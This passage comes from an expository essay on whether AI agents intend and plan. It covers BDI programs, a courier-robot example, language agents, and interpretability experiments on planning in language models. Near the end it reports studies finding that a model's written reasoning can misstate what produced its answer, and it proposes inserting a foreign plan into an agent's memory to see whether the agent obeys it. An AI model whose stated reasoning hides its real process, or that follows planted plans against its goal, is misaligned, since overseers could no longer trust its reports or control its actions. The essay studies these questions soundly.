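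Later that year, *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) turned the idea into multiple-choice tests. A model counted as intending to be helpful if it chose a helpful answer, then switched to a different helpful answer when the prompt said that the first outcome had already occurred. GPT-4 and the largest Claude, Llama and Mistral models scored almost perfectly, and the smallest models did worst. Another test looked for unethical means to an end, such as spreading rumours about a superior so that the user could get that person's job. No model consistently chose such means when they were necessary and dropped them when they were not. The researchers acknowledged that GPT-4 had written the questions, which made its results partly circular. They added that the scores are evidence of intent only if one accepts their behavioural measure of it.

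### Whether a fixed plan library passes

The courier robot's program contains no utility. An engineer could assign 1 to a delivery and 0 to anything else, but no line of the program would use these numbers. The behavioural version avoids this problem, because it requires only that the robot act differently once the delivery is certain.

Suppose the customer takes the parcel in the lobby and taps her card. The robot with a procedural goal climbs the stairs anyway, so by this test it did not intend the delivery. The robot with a declarative goal stays in the lobby, so it did intend the delivery. The causal test separates the two programs as Bickhard's criterion did. Suppose instead that a colleague has promised to carry the parcel up at eleven if it is still undelivered. The delivery is again certain, yet both robots set off, because neither program has a term for the promise. A human courier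 who heard about the promise and cared only that the parcel arrived would have no reason to go.

A stricter reading would deny the robot any choice of policy. Ward and colleagues took their view of agents from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects. A thermostat alone is not an agent by this test, because it would carry on as before if someone altered the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat most policies learned by reinforcement the same way, because these stay fixed after training.

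The robot's plan library resembles such a fixed policy. If the lift became slower than the stairs, the robot would still take the lift, because Lift comes first in the program. A programmer who knew about the change could swap the two plans. So speed was the programmer's reason for preferring the lift, not the robot's. The robot does take the stairs when the lift breaks down, but the programmer wrote that response in advance, so the policy has not changed.

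Kenton and colleagues remark that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them, which is a causal counterpart of derived intentionality. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), which uses Ward and colleagues' definition, also assesses intent at the level of design, where an outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason for an algorithm's structure.

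An agent can pass the causal test without having the stability that Bratman described. *The Reasons that Agents Act* argues in an appendix that its definition includes commitment, because choosing a policy commits the agent's future decisions. But every policy does this, including a policy of reconsidering everything at each step, so the definition does not distinguish the bold agents in the Tileworld from the cautious ones.

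### From behaviour to something inside the system

Both tests give better grounds for ascribing an intention, but neither tests for representation. Bridewell's list comes closer, because an engineer can apply it by looking inside the program. Its item on monitoring overlaps with Bickhard's system-detectable error when the program compares a plan's result with its goal. A program could satisfy most of the other items even if its terms weren't about anything.

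The behavioural version of the causal test does not examine the agent's internal workings, while the subjective version assumes that the agent has a model of causes and effects. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) shows why this assumption matters. It discusses a legal definition by which someone intends an outcome if she wants it, believes that her action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. The definition does not mention planning, so an agent that has only learned which actions bring rewards might seem to satisfy it. But the paper also questions whether an agent with no model of its actions' effects can have beliefs about them. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls a formal definition of intention an open problem, and cites Shoham and a co-author's description of the attempt to find one as "the road to hell".

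The best argument from behaviour to an internal model comes from Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*. They proved that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals with several steps, its policy determines an approximate model of its environment. Their procedure repeatedly offers the agent a choice between two goals. A competent agent tends to pursue the one it is more likely to achieve, so its choices reveal how probable different events are. Suppose that, for every goal of up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. The error in the estimate of a probability P is then at most

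√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If calling a lift brings it half the time, P is 0.5. For a perfect agent (δ = 0) with goals of up to 51 steps, the error is at most √(0.5 / 50) = 0.1. This method recovers nothing from agents that are good only at achieving the immediate result of their next action.

The theorem does not apply to the courier robot, which has delivery plans but none for the long, artificial goals in the procedure. It also assumes that the agent observes its whole environment and never acts at random, though *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result beyond these conditions. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that observing an agent's policy is "not sufficient" to identify its world model when the agent is not competent across the whole range of goals, because different models can fit the same behaviour.

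Where the theorem applies, it shows that an outsider can calculate a model from the agent's policy. A scientist can similarly work out past rainfall from a tree's rings, though the tree does not use them as a record. The agent is a better candidate than the tree for having representations, because its choices vary with the probabilities that the outsider recovers. But the theorem does not show that anything in the agent would detect that a prediction was false.

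## Written plans in agents built on language models, 2023 to 2026

Engineers could replace the courier robot's AgentSpeak interpreter with a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to continue a passage one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the order from room 12 and a report that the lift is not working, the model might write "Take the stairs to room 12 and hand over the parcel", although nobody supplied a recipe for using the stairs. A surrounding program stores this sentence and includes it in the model's input before the robot's next action. People can read this plan, but the model can still depart from it.

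### Memories, goals and plans as text

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *AI Wellbeing*, call such systems *language agents*. Their main examples are the characters that Park and colleagues created in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. A courier robot with the same design would work like this:

1. The program adds each observation to a *memory stream*, a growing list of English sentences such as "The lift is out of order."
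2. The list soon becomes too long to use whole, so the language model scores the memories for importance and picks out the relevant ones.
3. The program asks the model for general conclusions, such as "The lift often fails on Mondays", and stores them too.
4. The model receives the robot's goals and the selected memories, and writes a plan.
5. The program adds the plan to the memory stream, where it influences the model's later choices. The model can revise it when something unexpected happens.

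The initial description of one Smallville character included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The character invited the other residents, asked what they would like to do there, and used their answers in its planning.

Each part of a BDI program has a rough counterpart in this design:

| BDI program | Language agent | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Store of beliefs | Sentences in the memory stream | A sentence affects a decision only if the program retrieves it |
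| Goals | Sentences in the initial description | A goal does not call up a particular plan |
| Plan library | Usually none | The model writes each plan when the agent needs it |
| Triggers and contexts | The model's choice of words | No stated condition has to be true before a plan can start |
| Intention stack | The current plan in the memory stream | Nothing marks the step that is waiting, unless an engineer adds this |

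Some language agents do have a library. Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft using GPT-4, saves its instructions whenever it succeeds in making a new item, and can later use them as a single step in making something else. Unlike a dMARS agent's library, Voyager's grows while the agent runs, and GPT-4 writes the entries.

Plan selection is harder to trace in the language agent than in the AgentSpeak program. In the AgentSpeak program, Lift was not applicable after the fault because the belief `working(lift)` was missing. In the language agent, the sentence "The lift is out of order" makes a plan to use the stairs more likely, but no rule excludes the lift. If the model gives the sentence a low score, the program may leave it out of the prompt, and the robot may keep calling the lift even though its memory records that the lift is broken.

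The written plan also has less control over the robot than a plan on a stack. An AgentSpeak interpreter carries out the next step of the plan it has copied, but a language model reads the plan together with the latest events and generates a likely continuation of both. Agre and Chapman similarly compare a plan to directions from a friend, which an agent has to interpret as it goes along. How committed the robot is depends on how much the written plan affects the model's choices, which a reader can't tell from the plan's text alone.

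### Two ways of applying the BDI vocabulary

Most designers of language agents do not use BDI terms. In *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, Agiollo and Omicini (2025) applied those terms to such designs. They searched five academic databases for work that combines machine learning with agents, and included designs that never mention BDI if they could map them, at least partly, onto its parts. In their example, an agent's understanding of the world, kept as text, "can be easily mapped" onto a store of beliefs.

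Agiollo and Omicini argue that engineers need notions such as belief and intention to design agents well. Like Ricci and colleagues, they worry about *eliminativism*, the tendency of engineers to drop these notions once a language model seems to work without them. Their argument, like McCarthy's defence of ascription, concerns what helps an engineer, not what the program represents.

The mapping is also easier for beliefs than for intentions. Agiollo and Omicini describe intentions as desires that the agent has adopted for active pursuit and that must be consistent with one another. A memory stream can contain both a plan to deliver a parcel at eleven and a plan to charge until noon. The model may detect the conflict when it processes both, but the design does not require it to.

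Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues (2025) classed beliefs, desires and intentions as mental states in *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency*. An *ontology* here is a formal vocabulary that lets software draw conclusions from labelled data. Theirs has 22 classes, 71 relations and 547 axioms. Some axioms make Belief, Desire and Intention subclasses of MentalEntity, and others prevent anything from belonging to more than one of the three.

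If an engineer labels the courier robot's copy of Lift as an Intention, the software will infer that it is a mental entity. It would infer the same about a washing machine's timer with that label. The axioms therefore define how to use the word "intention" but give no reason to think that a particular record is an intention. The ontology's Justification class doesn't provide such a reason either, because it records the grounds for a mental state, such as the evidence for a belief. The ontology can also link a mental state to the state of the world it is about, but the user, or a program acting for the user, has to enter the link.

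A shared definition is still useful for exchanging data between programs, and Zuppiroli and colleagues tested whether it also helps a language model to reason. They gave GPT-4o nine problems about contradictions and mental states, with and without the ontology in the prompt. In two of the nine, the ontology helped it find inconsistencies it had otherwise missed. Its conclusions on the other seven did not change. One of the additional contradictions it reported was between being at work and buying water filters, but a person can buy them by telephone from work. The test examined GPT-4o's reasoning about the mental states in the examples, so even a better result would not have shown that GPT-4o had mental states itself.

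### The argument from functional role

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini go through the main theories of belief and desire and argue that language agents have beliefs and desires according to most of them. They say the best candidate for a belief is a sentence in the memory stream, and the best candidate for a desire is a sentence there describing what the agent wants.

On one theory, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The character in Smallville was disposed to act in ways that would lead to a successful party, given what it had recorded about the town. Interpretationists such as Dennett ask whether beliefs and desires make sense of the behaviour. It would be hard to explain why the character had so many separate conversations without the goal of a party.

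Other philosophers hold that beliefs and desires require an internal representation. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use three conditions from Jerry Fodor: the representation can be true or false, or satisfied or unsatisfied; it has causal powers; and the generalisations of everyday psychology are largely true of it. They argue that the stored sentences meet all three, and conclude that the agents' "language of thought is English". They allow that a theory that defines belief by the details of human cognition might exclude language agents.

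The first condition needs more support than they give it. A sentence in English can be true or false, but so can a sentence in the sheik's unread encyclopaedia, so the argument depends on what the agent does with the sentence. Suppose a programmer inserts a function that negates every plan before storing it and undoes the negation before the model reads it. The file says "Do not take the stairs", and the robot takes the stairs. A defender can reasonably reply that the agent's design determines how to translate the file, and that on the correct translation the robot plans to take the stairs. But then the English words alone do not determine what the robot plans.

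Bradley (2025), in *Cognitive representation and AI wellbeing*, objects that the behaviour and architecture of language agents raise doubts about whether they have beliefs and desires of the relevant sort, and calls for closer attention to what philosophers and cognitive scientists say about such states. According to a narrower objection, many language agents are genuine agents, but a desire has to do much more than represent a goal.

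Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's treatment of puppets creates a further difficulty. They deny that a marionette has beliefs, even if it behaves as though it does, because the puppeteer's thoughts about its movements explain those movements. For the same reason, they deny that characters in a novel have beliefs if the novelist decides what each character does by working out what someone with those beliefs and desires would do. A language agent looks rather like such a character, because its program gives the model a description of a person and prompts it to predict what that person will do next. If the model has beliefs about the person's behaviour, the agent seems to be the model's puppet and so, on their account, to have no beliefs of its own.

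They could answer that the model is part of the agent, since they compare it to the agent's cerebral cortex, and a person is not a puppet of her own cortex. But then the text files cannot be all of the agent's psychology, because the part that interprets them is inside the model. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, therefore examine the model itself and ask whether it has internal representations and dispositions to act.

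Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that these agents have beliefs and desires, and mention that the agents form plans from them, but the argument does not address intention. The sentence "Take the stairs" would count as an intention in Bratman's sense only if it also settled how to get to room 12, so that the model did not reconsider the route without good reason.

### Renaming the words in a written plan

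McDermott's renaming test did not change the AgentSpeak program's behaviour, but it can change a language agent's. Suppose an engineer replaces "lift" with "g7" in all the agent's files and in the commands it can give. The model may then fail to infer that a g7 can break down, or that the stairs are an alternative. The word "lift" affects the robot's behaviour through what the model learned about lifts from its training text, and no programmer specified how the model uses the word.

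The spelling itself still doesn't matter. If the engineer also replaced "lift" with "g7" throughout the training text and retrained the model, she would expect much the same behaviour as before, because that behaviour depends on the pattern in which people use the word.

A language model's response to a written plan depends on learned connections between the plan's words and many others, unlike an AgentSpeak interpreter's handling of a plan. This difference weakens the argument that calling a plan "activated" describes the program only from outside. If a robot is outside room 21 and its plan gives room 12, the model may point out the mismatch without a rule for that case. If the robot then turns back, it has detected its own error, as Bickhard required.

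A sceptic can reply that the pattern comes from people who used the words to talk about real lifts, so the model's words have only derived intentionality. Connections between words also don't link "room 12" to a particular door, so the agent still needs the camera and the motors for that. The label "plan" on a text file is still a designer's choice. The model could produce the sentence and then act for unrelated reasons, so researchers have to find out what inside the model leads to its output.

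### A rhyme chosen in advance

A model writing a rhyming couplet is *improvising* if it chooses each word in turn and looks for a rhyme only at the end of the line, and *planning* if it settles on the rhyme first and writes a line that leads to it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) therefore counts a model as planning only if it has an internal representation of a later word that is active early and influences all the words leading up to it.

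Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. They trained a second network, called a *transcoder*, to imitate parts of the model using 30 million *features*, many of which respond to a recognisable concept. They then gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

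Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers suppressed them and strengthened a feature for "green" taken from another poem, which made the model more likely to end the line with "green". When they tried this at each token in turn, it worked only at the line break. The experiment changed something inside the model and altered a word several tokens later, so its evidence for a plan doesn't rest on an observer's interpretation of the finished couplet.

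Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Either the model does not always plan, or the transcoder misses some of the features. They also say that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are the successes.

In this example, the features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break. This shows that the model represented possible endings in advance, but it does not show that the model had settled on one, as an intention in Bratman's sense would require.

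### Information that a model contains but does not use

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set two conditions for saying that a language model plans. Its internal representation of a later word must cause it to write that word (*forward planning*), and must also cause it to write earlier words that prepare for it (*backward planning*). They argue that detecting a future word in the model's activity is not enough to show planning. For example, a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on has no need to plan, but a researcher can still predict its later output from its present state.

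They tested this with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an", but only because "accountant" comes after it. They compared five Qwen-3 models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 14 billion *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. The two smallest always chose "a", while the largest chose "an" in over 80 per cent of the cases that called for it.

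Features for the planned noun were already active before the article. When Hanna and Ameisen switched them off in cases where a model had correctly chosen "an", the model did worse. When they made the features five times stronger in cases where it had failed, it did much better, but strengthening randomly chosen features did not have this effect. The effect was much weaker when they stopped the features from acting through other features, so "accountant" raises the probability of "an" largely through those other features. This is good evidence of backward planning, though only over one word.

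Hanna and Ameisen found little planning over longer distances. They gave the models 985 first lines of couplets, and the larger models found a rhyme more than half the time. These models often identified a rhyme early but did not adapt the words before it. By contrast, they say Lindsey and colleagues changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, separated the information in a model from the information it uses. They studied models from three families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, with up to 70 billion parameters, and carried out two tests:

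- *Probing:* they trained a simple classifier on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyming word from the model's internal state, and tested it on 200 others.
- *Patching:* they replaced the internal state at one token with the state from a couplet that had a different rhyme, and checked whether the model switched to that rhyme.

In the largest model of each family, the probe could detect information about the coming rhyme at the line break. But patching there had a substantial effect only in Gemma-3-27B. At the best layer, 63 per cent of its completions switched to the other rhyme (95 per cent confidence interval, 48 to 78 per cent). The interval is wide because the figure comes from only five pairs of prompts, with 20 completions for each. In the other models the effect was close to zero, and they relied on the last word of the first line throughout.

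An observer using a probe could therefore report that Llama-3.1-70B had a plan for its rhyme at the line break, even though the model was not using the information found there to choose the rhyme. That information is like an entry in the courier robot's log that predicts the robot's next action but is read by no other part of the program.

Ma and Rui traced the effect in Gemma-3-27B to five *attention heads*, components that carry information from one token to another. When they altered only the path from the rhyme word through these heads to the line break, 57 per cent of completions switched. In this model, they could therefore identify where the information mattered and most of the route it took to get there.

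Other studies suggest that such results depend on the model and the method. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that altering the activity at a single token can change a later rhyme or answer, in tests on four families of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) repeated the line-break experiment on open models and found that the size of the effect varied by six orders of magnitude between transcoders. The size therefore reflects the transcoder more than the model, so it is not a sound basis for ranking models by how much they plan.

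A plan for a rhyme also concerns one word, whereas the courier robot's plan is a sequence of actions. The closest comparison is a system with no written plans. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent that learned by trial and reward to solve puzzles by pushing boxes. Researchers used small probes to find the agent's representations of coming moves, then altered those representations on levels that had a shortcut. The agent formed a worse plan and carried it out. This is like changing the route in the robot's memory so that it takes the long way round, except that no programmer had designed a place to store the agent's plan.

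### When a written plan guides the action

These experiments concern plans that the models did not write down. A written plan raises a different problem, because the same internal process might produce both the plan and the robot's action without the plan affecting the action.

An internal step can affect an answer without appearing in the text. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answered "Austin" without mentioning Texas, but when they replaced the model's features for Texas with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the reasoning that models write out, and reported that it can fail to reflect what produced the answer. A sensible plan in a language agent's file may therefore be a poor guide to why the agent acts.

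On the account of belief and intention described in *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, an attitude is a state that carries information, can have effects, has content that we can evaluate, and plays a certain role in the system. To find out whether a written plan has the right effects, an engineer can change it and leave everything else alone. Suppose both routes to room 12 are open and the robot's file says "Take the stairs":

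| What the engineer changes | If the plan guides the robot | If the text only accompanies the action |
|---|---|---|
| She replaces "stairs" with "lift" in the plan | The robot takes the lift | It takes the stairs anyway |
| She does this while the robot is still choosing where to wait | It waits near the lift | It waits near the stairs |
| She offers a slightly faster route, with and without the plan in the file | It is less likely to switch when the plan is there | The plan makes no difference |

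The first test is close to McCarthy's condition for deliberate action, which is that the output would have been different if the intention had been different. This is much easier to test in an agent with a written plan than in a person, because the engineer can edit one word of the plan. The second test checks for something like Hanna and Ameisen's backward planning, since the plan should affect the steps that prepare for the ride as well as the ride itself. The third checks for the stability that Bratman thought distinctive of intentions.

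Deleting the plan would be less informative, because if the robot still took the stairs, the model might have worked out the same plan again from its goals and memories.

A robot that passed the first test might still be treating the sentence as an order. Language models learn to follow written instructions, and "Take the lift" could have the same effect whether the model wrote it or a stranger added it to the file. A human courier who found an unfamiliar plan in her handwriting would probably wonder where it came from and check it against what she was trying to do. The engineer could test whether the robot does the same by inserting a plan that defeats its goal, such as taking the parcel to room 21. If the robot goes there without objection, the text controls its action, but the plan does not depend on the goal it is supposed to serve.
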